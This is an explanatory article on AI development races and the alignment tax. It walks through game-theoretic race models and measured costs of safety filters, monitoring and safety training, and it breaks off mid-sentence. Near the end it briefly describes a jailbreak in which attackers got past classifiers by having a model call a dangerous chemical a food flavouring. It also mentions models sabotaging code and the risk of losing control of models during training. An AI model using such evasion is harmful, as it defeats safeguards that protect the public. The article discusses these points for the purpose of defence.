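# AI races when alignment works but costs performance

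## The cost of alignment and why a race makes it matter

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their developers intend. Much of the writing on it is about whether this can be done for systems more capable than people. Even if developers had methods that worked whenever they used them, an aligned system might take longer to train and test than an otherwise identical unaligned one, or do some tasks less well. These drawbacks matter because the developers are companies and states competing to build the most capable systems first, and the methods would protect nobody if the winner didn't use them.

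### The alignment tax

The cost is usually called the "alignment tax", a term from Paul Christiano's 2019 talk *Current work in AI alignment* (published 2020). A developer may have to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what the developer wants and one that is more competent. The tax is the gap between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines a "safety tax" as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one.

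The word "equivalent" excludes from the tax any money that a developer spends on making a system more competent, even if the extra competence also prevents accidents. Rohin Shah noted in his summary of Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* that Christiano's tax applies only to alignment. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to leave alignment out. If aligning a system eliminates all of its performance, which LessWrong's entry *Alignment tax* labels "Max Tax", a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system.

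A developer can pay in more than one currency. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written at OpenAI in the days of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, separated three:

- Development taxes are money, computing power and staff time, including researchers' hours and wages for the people who rate a model's answers.
- Performance taxes are lost capability. Leike proposed to measure them by the extra computing power that makes up the loss. If an aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned twin, the tax is 100 percent.
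- Time-to-deployment taxes are delay, the weeks or months between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, reusing data and code had brought it down to three.

Developers can trade some of these forms of the alignment tax against each other. For example, a company can recover lost performance by spending more on computing to run its aligned model for longer. Delay is harder to reduce by spending money, because some steps must follow others. Leike also expected more capable models to outgrow the old methods, so improving the current process would do little to shorten later delays. The size of the tax in practice has to be measured. Some measured taxes are negative, since alignment training can make a model more useful, and the trouble arises when the tax is positive.

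### Why a lone developer would usually pay

Suppose a developer has no rivals, and its finished system will be worth 100 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. Skipping the alignment method brings a 20 percent chance of disaster, which gives skipping an expected value of 80, so the developer should accept any alignment tax below 20. If the tax takes the form of delay, the developer can wait, because the system will still be worth building next year.

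Even without competitors, a developer would not pay every alignment tax. Customers value a weaker model less, and each day of delay costs sales, as Leike points out. The developer also counts only the 100 it would lose in a disaster. If the rest of the world would lose a thousand times as much, a tax of 25 would be well worth paying for humanity, but the developer would still skip the alignment work.

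A rival makes this worse, because a weaker or later system now also lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause inefficiently early deployment even where firms that maximised their joint profit would have the same incentives as society. Leike thought that a performance tax of only 10 percent might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch suppliers easily. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The competitors' models were more widely adopted. Leike called this only a correlation, and it is weak evidence because the products differed in several other ways.

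### Two labs and one prize

A simple game lets us calculate the effect of a rival. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and a lab gets 0 if it loses or if there is a disaster. Each lab either accepts the alignment tax or skips alignment. Only the winner's choice affects safety, and a disaster happens 20 percent of the time if the winner skipped alignment and never if it didn't. If both labs make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. If only one skips alignment, it wins 80 percent of the time.

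If both labs align their AI, each has a 0.5 chance of winning 100, so each expects 50. If only one does, the lab that skips alignment wins with probability 0.8 and then avoids disaster with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. The other lab wins with probability 0.2 and expects 20. If both skip alignment, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

A lab does better by skipping alignment whatever its rival does. Skipping yields 64 rather than 50 if the rival aligns its AI, and 40 rather than 20 if the rival skips. Both labs therefore skip, and each gets 40 when it could have had 50. Their odds of winning are even, as they would be if both had aligned, but there is now a 20 percent chance of disaster.

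This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. If one lab alone went back to accepting the performance loss from alignment, it would fall from 40 to 20. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the competitors, and here both labs would prefer a different outcome. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, applies it to two countries such as the United States and China. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They can get stuck in an outcome where either would lose by changing strategy alone, though both would gain by changing together.

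Real labs probably wouldn't get there in a single decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early race model that many later ones build on, suggests a more gradual route in which each team reduces its precautions a little, then a little more in response to the others, until no further cut is worth making.

Suppose next that researchers find an alignment method that reduces performance less, so that a lab that skips alignment wins only 55 percent of the time against one that doesn't. Skipping is as dangerous as before. But if its rival aligns, a lab now expects 0.55 × 0.8 × 100 = 44 from skipping, compared with 50 from aligning. If its rival skips, it expects 40 from skipping and 45 from aligning. Each lab does better by aligning whatever its rival does, so both align.

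| Choices | Payoffs if a skipper beats a payer 80% of the time | Payoffs if a skipper beats a payer 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 50 each | 50 each |
| One skips | Skipper 64, payer 20 | Skipper 44, payer 45 |
| Both skip | 40 each | 40 each |

Whatever its rival does, a lab should align its AI below 60 percent and skip alignment above 62.5 percent. Between those values, each lab does best by copying the other, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to align and also for both to skip. The outcome then depends on what each lab expects its rival to do.

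According to LessWrong's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax: developers can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. In the game with 80 percent odds, one lab's willingness to accept the tax achieves little. That lab has an expected payoff of 20, and the lab that skips alignment still wins four times out of five.

The size of the tax implied by these odds depends on how much a lead improves a lab's chance of winning. In the contest that Jensen and colleagues use, that chance equals the lab's share of the labs' total performance. Odds of 80 percent then imply that the tax reduces a lab's performance by three quarters, and odds of 55 percent imply a reduction of about 18 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models arrival dates instead. In the main version of its model, each month of head start multiplies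 a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that skips the tax would need a lead of about 18 months to win 80 percent of the time, and less than three months to win 55 percent.

Neither conversion is a measurement, and Gan picked the monthly figure so that the model would reproduce a racing speed chosen beforehand. But the conversions help identify a disagreement. Under the performance-share rule, a lab that skipped alignment to avoid the 10 percent tax that worried Leike would have only about 53 percent odds of winning, and both labs would accept the tax. Leike must have had in mind a market in which a small performance lead brings a large advantage. Whether AI is such a market matters as much as the size of the tax.

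### The risk that falls on others

In the game so far, a lab that loses gets 0 whether or not the winner causes a disaster, so the winner's carelessness can't hurt it. But in a real disaster, labs could lose their existing businesses and their employees could die. To include these losses, we can return to the version with 80 percent odds and subtract a further 50 from each lab's payoff if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

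When one lab skips alignment and the other doesn't, disaster strikes 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), which lowers each lab's average payoff by 8. The first lab still does better by skipping, because 64 minus 8 leaves it with 56, compared with 50 if it doesn't skip. It doesn't take into account its rival's loss of 8 or the harm to everybody who does not own a lab.

Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, so it ignores the rest. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The contest for the prize is a separate reason to hurry, and would remain even if a lab bore the whole danger itself. Gan's model has three labs and covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three labs and maximises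 their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent. If the prize no longer depended on speed but the hazard externality remained, the labs would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, so they are not evidence about real labs. The share of the risk attributed to each cause also depends on which one is removed first. Removing the contest closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it goes first, but only about 39 percent if the hazard externality has already been removed. The order matters because the two causes amplify each other, as a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will race much harder for the same prize.

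A larger stake in survival does not always rescue the labs. Let a disaster cost each lab 300 instead of 50. If both skip, each now expects 40 − 60 = −20, so both would be better off had the race never started. Yet a lab that switched to paying while its rival skipped would expect 20 − 48 = −28. Its own care would lower the chance of disaster only from 20 to 16 percent, and it would give up most of its chance of winning. (Both paying is an equilibrium too at this stake, if each lab trusts the other to pay.)

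Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A company leader who warns of catastrophe while spending billions on the race may therefore be sincere.

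### Skipping, racing and harm

The game depends on two numbers, and each corresponds to a question about real competitors. The skipper's odds of winning reflect the size of the alignment tax, and they correspond to whether competing companies and states would leave out alignment methods that they know and could use. The 20 percent is the danger of skipping. Fear of it is one reason to hold back, so it corresponds to whether competitors would race harder once they no longer feared misalignment. An alignment method that sacrifices less performance changes the skipper's odds. A technology that is less dangerous when developers are careless lowers the 20 percent, which can make skipping more attractive.

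Even if labs race harder, the world may not become more dangerous, because harm depends on what the speed leads to. In the two-lab game, if both labs accept the performance loss from alignment, they can go as fast as they like without causing a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that advance towards a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. Firms below the threshold race without risk until they reach it, and can then switch to pacing, which means developing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. If the firms start three years of top-speed progress below the threshold, and it rises at half their top speed, they can race safely for six years.

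Delay can also do harm. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety researchers learn something in the extra months. Without that learning, it only lengthens the world's exposure to a dangerous system, so even a rule shared by all the labs would not slow them down.

Abraham and colleagues list other harms besides an AI escaping control: non-experts using AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that escalates to war. An AI that does exactly what its developers intend could contribute to either.

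## The "Racing to the Precipice" model, step by step

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models a race among any number of teams, each of which can choose any level of precaution, whereas the two labs in the game above had only two options. It also derives each team's odds of winning from its capability instead of taking them as given. The result is a set of short formulas for how the risk of disaster depends on the alignment tax, enmity, the number of teams and what the teams know about each other.

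### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s, which depends only on that team's precautions, and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and give the example of e = 0.4, where a firm finds a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

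The alignment tax for full safety is always one unit, subtracted from a team's capability, so a larger μ makes the tax smaller relative to the differences between teams. If μ is 1, that unit is the entire gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams, and the strongest team taking full precautions could only tie with the weakest team taking none. If μ is 10, the unit is a tenth of the range, and skill will usually decide the race.

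A team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, whereas the risk from skipping precautions in the game with two labs is 20 percent. Changing this risk changes how hard the teams race.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

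To find s, suppose that one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, so it now beats a rival that would have finished less than ε ahead. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which is smaller when capabilities are more spread out because close finishes are rarer. A win is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing gains the team es. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

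The cost arises when the team would have won anyway. That happens 1/n of the time, and the team then launches an AI that is more dangerous by ε. The cost of trimming is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium a small trim neither gains nor loses anything, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

Where the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

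With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team expects a payoff of 0.25. Both would expect 0.5 if they took full precautions, but each could then do better by taking fewer. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.595). The rival has the same incentive, and both teams keep gaining from further cuts until their safety levels reach one half.

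### When teams know their capabilities

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has good reason to protect the prize. A weak team wins only by gambling. In equilibrium each team's safety is proportional to its capability, up to the maximum of 1:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1).

Trimming safety hurts a team only if it wins, which requires all n − 1 rivals to be weaker. If safety is k times capability, a rival that is one unit stronger scores only 1 − k higher, because it puts the other k into safety. Trimming by ε therefore lets a team overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) stronger. Setting the benefit of trimming equal to the harm, as before, gives e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, and solving for k gives the formula. With two teams and full enmity, a team's safety level is half its capability.

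If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's margin over the runner-up Δ. To win, the runner-up must take precautions that are lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as es is no greater than Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

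s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its margin is at least e. A leader that is only just ahead can afford almost none.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalise the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In the special case that matches the original, they find that the runner-up keeps competing by choosing a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e. This brings its score level with the leader's, so the leader can't add precautions without losing. At full enmity, the runner-up takes no precautions.

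Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues write that the practical lessons hold "should these results persist in more realistic models". Some of the results have persisted better than others.

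### A smaller tax and a decisive lead

Risk falls as μ rises, whatever the teams know about capabilities. When μ is close to 0, the safety tax is much larger than any difference in capability, and no team takes precautions. When two teams at full enmity know neither team's capability, the risk falls to zero once μ reaches 2, even though full safety at that point still uses up half the range of capability.

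The size of the effect depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a contest between two states in which luck also matters. A lead of one unit multiplies a state's odds of winning by 2.718 to the power m, where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning regardless of who leads. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 2, 65 percent at m = 6, and 88 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the original model.

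More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises steadily with decisiveness, m, when capabilities are unknown or private. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher when the race is fully decisive than when it is a coin toss. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply with m, then declines slightly once m exceeds 20.

If luck matters enough (m of 2 or less), two states that know they are equally capable, with full enmity between them, can both take full precautions and neither gains by trimming them. At m = 2, a state that dropped all its precautions would beat its careful equal 88 percent of the time, but it is still better off careful because dropping them all ruins the prize every time. The two labs in the earlier game skipped alignment for only an 80 percent chance of winning, because skipping would ruin their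 prize just one time in five. The high risks in the table therefore come from races in which very small leads decide the winner, and applying them to an AI market requires evidence that small leads are decisive there too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues look for such evidence in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission in open journals. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Funding soared, and the project later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the race became more decisive and therefore more dangerous. The sequence fits, but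 the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised enmity at about the same time, so the effects of decisiveness and enmity can't be separated in this case.

### Enmity, below and above one

Less enmity always means less risk in the original model. When teams know nothing, or know everything, the risk formulas contain μ and e only as the ratio μ/e, so halving enmity reduces risk exactly as much as doubling μ. This is why the second and third rows of the table match in those two columns.

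The finding also holds in uncertain races. Emery-Xu and colleagues also separate two sources of enmity. One is existing hostility. They presume that the United States would have run fewer risks if its rival for the bomb had been Britain rather than Germany. The other is how much the loser would suffer. Even bitter rivals would not take great risks to field a slightly better tank first, since coming second would do them little harm. Likewise, two companies whose founders are friends have an e close to 1 if the market leaves the loser with nothing. Arrangements for sharing the prize therefore have the same effect as lower enmity, and Bova and colleagues model a pledge by firms to donate part of any windfall in this way.

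Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Their reasoning for the no-information case still applies at those levels. With two teams, raising e from 1 to 1.5 increases the risk from 50 to 67 percent at μ = 1, and from 0 to 33 percent at μ = 2. The model therefore understates the risk in any race with this much enmity.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. They let the loss from a catastrophe, C, exceed the value of winning. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, whose model they think covers only part of the range of strategic situations.

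Giving catastrophe a negative payoff changes the original model less than it seems to, because a utility scale has no natural zero. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage. Compared with winning, a team gives up W if it loses and 1 + C in a catastrophe, so losing is W/(1 + C) times as bad as a catastrophe. That fraction is the original model's enmity, e. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and C is 3, enmity is 0.25. The original model can therefore represent a disaster as any number of times worse than defeat, and it predicts that teams will be more careful when they see disaster as much worse.

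### More teams

When teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, adding competitors raises the risk (or leaves it at zero). A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε gains ε × es/μ from its better chance of winning, however many teams there are. Its expected loss from the added danger is only ε/n, because it launches its less safe AI only if it wins, and that becomes less likely as n grows. With μ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent.

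Public information leads to a similar result for a different reason. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. The leader's average margin is μ/(n + 1), and a smaller margin leaves less room for precautions. The risk rises from 67 to 83 percent.

With private information, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent when μ = 5, but raises it from 56 percent to 72 percent when μ = 1.

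Each new team in this model brings its own capability into the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also ask what happens when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. As the industry fragments, firms shift resources from safety to speed. Total speed rises, and so does the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once built, will be catastrophic. Fragmentation therefore adds danger even if it attracts no new money or talent. This supports Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know nothing or everything, but through a different mechanism.

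Armstrong and colleagues include no outcome in which nobody builds AI, so their formulas have no counterpart to the newer model's critical number of firms, above which reaching AGI has negative expected value. In the newer model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer or more dangerous depends on which side of that threshold the market is on. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers put some of them into safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work. In a crowded market, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

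So if this model is right, a rule such as "more computing power means more risk" can't hold across all markets. But the threshold is theoretical, and nobody can tell from it alone whether three or four leading companies are too many.

### Is it safer not to know?

The best-known result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Teams without it are always at least as safe as teams that know their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions.

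The formulas don't generally support the abstract's stronger claim that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. At full enmity, making private capabilities public adds risk once μ exceeds 1. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and that quickly becomes less likely as μ grows. With public information, the runner-up only has to be close, which remains fairly likely. But in the bottom row of the table, the risk is higher with private information (56 percent) than with public information (42 percent). For two teams at an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer whenever μ is below about 1.67.

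Luck strengthens the case for making information public. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot risk against decisiveness, m, for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. At these values the original formulas give almost exactly the same risk, 49 percent, for private and public information, so any difference between the two in the plot comes from decisiveness. Public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6, where luck matters more.

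When m is 6, luck plays very little part in the race. A state that dropped all precautions would beat an equally capable and fully careful rival 99.8 percent of the time. If luck matters more than that, openness is safer, at least for these values of μ and enmity. This is because two teams that know they are level cut their precautions when a tiny edge would decide the race, but quickly become more careful when luck makes that edge less decisive. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak teams that gamble to make up a large gap, and a little luck hardly changes their position.

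Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each effect. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead and sped up its own programme. This fits the idea that publicity is dangerous between close rivals. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own.

"Racing to the Precipice" uses intercontinental missiles to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States then built over a thousand missiles by 1965. By the paper's own account, however, the United States had learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Most of the build-up must have come after that discovery, so ignorance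 can't be the main explanation. The paper's examples also involve countries building more or building faster, and only loosely involve skimping on safety, so they are more useful as illustrations of the model than as evidence for it.

Firms that hold back by mutual consent also need information to notice when one of them stops. A model in which each firm chooses only once can't include this use of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can hide its newest models before releasing them. If it can hide them for six months, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of top-speed progress before its rival, which is keeping pace with safety research, can react. Longer concealment makes secret racing more tempting, and at intermediate levels of risk, pacing breaks down once the delay passes a certain length.

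The advice to keep teams ignorant therefore depends on teams not knowing even their own strength, which is hard to arrange for companies that test their models constantly. If teams do know their own strength, hiding it from rivals helps mainly when enmity is high and small leads are decisive. Secrecy also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

### One choice, made once

Armstrong and colleagues imagine precautions eroding gradually but calculate only the end point. Each team chooses once, at the same time as the others, so it can't make its restraint depend on theirs. Letting teams do this can change the outcome, as it does for the firms that pace each other. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits in advance to a slower and safer course leads its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris.

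It also matters that teams in the original model can choose any level of safety. Full precautions are unstable there because any team can gain by cutting them slightly. Roussel and colleagues give states only two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For some values, it is then stable for both states to pause and also stable for both to race, as in the two-lab game when the odds for a lab that skipped precautions were between 60 and 62.5 percent. A state that trusts its rival to pause can't cut safety slightly, because its only alternative is to abandon the pause altogether.

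A continuous choice of safety level seems to better describe a company that can shorten its testing a week at a time. A yes-or-no choice fits a government deciding whether to ban a kind of training run, provided that others could detect even small violations by that government.

### One winner, and one disaster for all

Competition is fiercer when only one team can win. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings (2020)*, by contrast, teams divide the benefits in proportion to their speed over many rounds. A slightly faster team then earns only slightly more, and a careful team still earns something. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain. If they do, real enmity is lower than a winner-takes-all model implies, and teams are less tempted to skip safety precautions.

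Having several developers reach the goal can add risk, because each of them may launch something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this by letting the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. With unknown capabilities, μ = 1, full enmity and no luck in the race, the risk is 50 percent if only the winner's precautions count. It rises to 75 percent if both sides' precautions count equally, because each state then controls only half of the safety that protects its prize and so takes fewer precautions.

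The model also assumes that a disaster leaves the winner and losers equally badly off. Bova and colleagues point out that such a disaster needn't mean extinction. An accident that led governments to ban the technology completely would also leave all firms equally badly off. Other accidents would ruin only the firm responsible. *To regulate or not (2019)* models that case, with developers who ignore safety bearing the risk individually.

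In this model, teams are more careful when the loser can survive a failure of the winner's AI. In the earlier example of two ignorant teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the loser gets 0 if the winner's AI fails. If the loser gets 0.5 instead, each team raises its safety from one half to two thirds, and the risk falls from 50 to 33 percent. Teams have less reason to take risks to win because they may still get something if they lose to a reckless rival. A model in which a failure ruins every team therefore suits an AI that escapes all control, but it overestimates the risk of a product failure that bankrupts only its maker.

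Competitors may also differ in how much a disaster would hurt them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocratic governments might mind a disaster less than democratic ones. In that case, the autocracy takes fewer precautions, and a democracy racing against it also takes fewer than it would against another democracy.

### Everyone knows the danger

Every team in the model knows exactly how likely its own AI is to cause a disaster. Real developers have to estimate this, and a race favours those who estimate too low. For example, two ignorant teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 would both choose full safety. If one of them wrongly believes that half the usual precautions are enough to remove all danger, it takes only half, saves half a unit of capability, and wins 72 percent of the time against a rival unaware of the mistake. Half of those wins end in disaster, so the risk rises from 0 to 36 percent.

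No one in this example wanted to gamble. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that developers prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. The same holds for developers who merely think they are already safe. Teams that overestimate the danger don't offset this error, because they take precautions they don't need and fall behind, so a more optimistic team launches first.

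## How large the cost of alignment is

In the two-lab game, both labs skip alignment if a lab that skips it beats one that doesn't 80 percent of the time, and neither skips it if the figure is 55 percent. Which case is closer to reality depends partly on the size of the alignment tax. Developers and academic researchers have quantified the extra computing, lost capability and delay. Many of their figures are small or shrinking, but most are for methods that stop people from misusing a model, which are easier to test than methods that stop a model from acting against its developers.

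### Extra computing

The cost of alignment has fallen most steeply for the filters that Anthropic puts around its Claude models. These "Constitutional Classifiers" are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block exchanges that would help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. The new version adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

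*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the cost of filtering came down. The old system judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could get past it by, for example, having Claude refer to a dangerous chemical as a food flavouring. The first change was to use a filter that reads each answer together with the request. This caught more of these attacks but cost about 50 percent more to run.

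The saving came from using this filter less often. A first filter that needs little computation now screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. It can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with more efficient filter models, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first filter with a "probe", a simple calculation on numbers that Claude's network produces anyway while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and brought the total reduction to a factor of more than 40. The figures are consistent, since 23.7 percent, raised by half and divided by 40, is a little under 1 percent. The new system is also harder to break, as testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old one.

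These filters guard against misuse and are not alignment training. They don't change what Claude tries to do, and they wouldn't catch a model that quietly sabotaged its developers' code. But they show how quickly engineers can reduce a safeguard's computing overhead when they have a commercial reason to. Cunningham and colleagues write that the old system's overhead and refusals had limited where Anthropic could use it.

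OpenAI's recent monitoring costs more, adding about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The article also reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company introduced safeguards in August 2026 to avoid losing control of its models during training, including closer monitoring of the models and better isolation of the environments where it tests them. These safeguards are closer to alignment than a weapons filter is, because the danger they address comes from the model itself.

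A 20 percent surcharge for monitoring would not make the labs in the two-lab game skip it if performance rises in proportion to computing power. A lab without the monitoring could do 1.2 times as much as its rival on the same budget, so under Jensen and colleagues' performance-share rule it would win about 55 percent of the time (1.2 divided by 2.2).

### Lost capability

Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Machine-learning researchers call this loss the "safety tax", a narrower use of the phrase than Jensen and colleagues'. They mostly study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They train such a model to refuse harmful requests and compare its scores on mathematics, science or programming tests before and after. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop in performance, or zero if performance rises.

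Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning performance. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model separately on three existing collections of safety examples. Each collection raised its rate of safe answers from 38 percent to at least 98 percent, but its average reasoning score fell from 57.8 percent to 40.7, 21.1 or 18.5 percent, depending on the collection. In the worst case, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 81.4 to 10.2 percent.

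Xie and colleagues suspected that the examples did damage because other AI systems or people had written them, in a style of reasoning unfamiliar to the model. So they had the model rephrase each example in its own words before training on it. This removed between a fifth and three quarters of the drop and left the model almost as safe, but even in the best case it lost 9 points.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second cause. The first few words of an answer largely determine whether a model will refuse a harmful request, yet ordinary safety training teaches the model to imitate every word of an example equally. Most of this imitation has nothing to do with safety and can disturb the model's reasoning. In the paper's method, the model writes its own answers and a frozen copy of it, given extra safety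 instructions, corrects them, so training changes almost nothing where the two already agree.

By late 2026, the best methods had removed most or all of the measured drop. The table shows average test scores in percent. The studies used different tests, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Study and model | Before safety training | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
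| Sun, Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report still better results. Their method raised the average reasoning score on all four models they tested, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. On one of these models, an older method had lowered the score from 67.7 to 62.9.

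The method of Sun, Liu and colleagues shows how it is possible to avoid the loss. At each step of training, they calculate the change to the model that would most improve safety, g_s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product g_s · g_r is negative, they replace the safety change with

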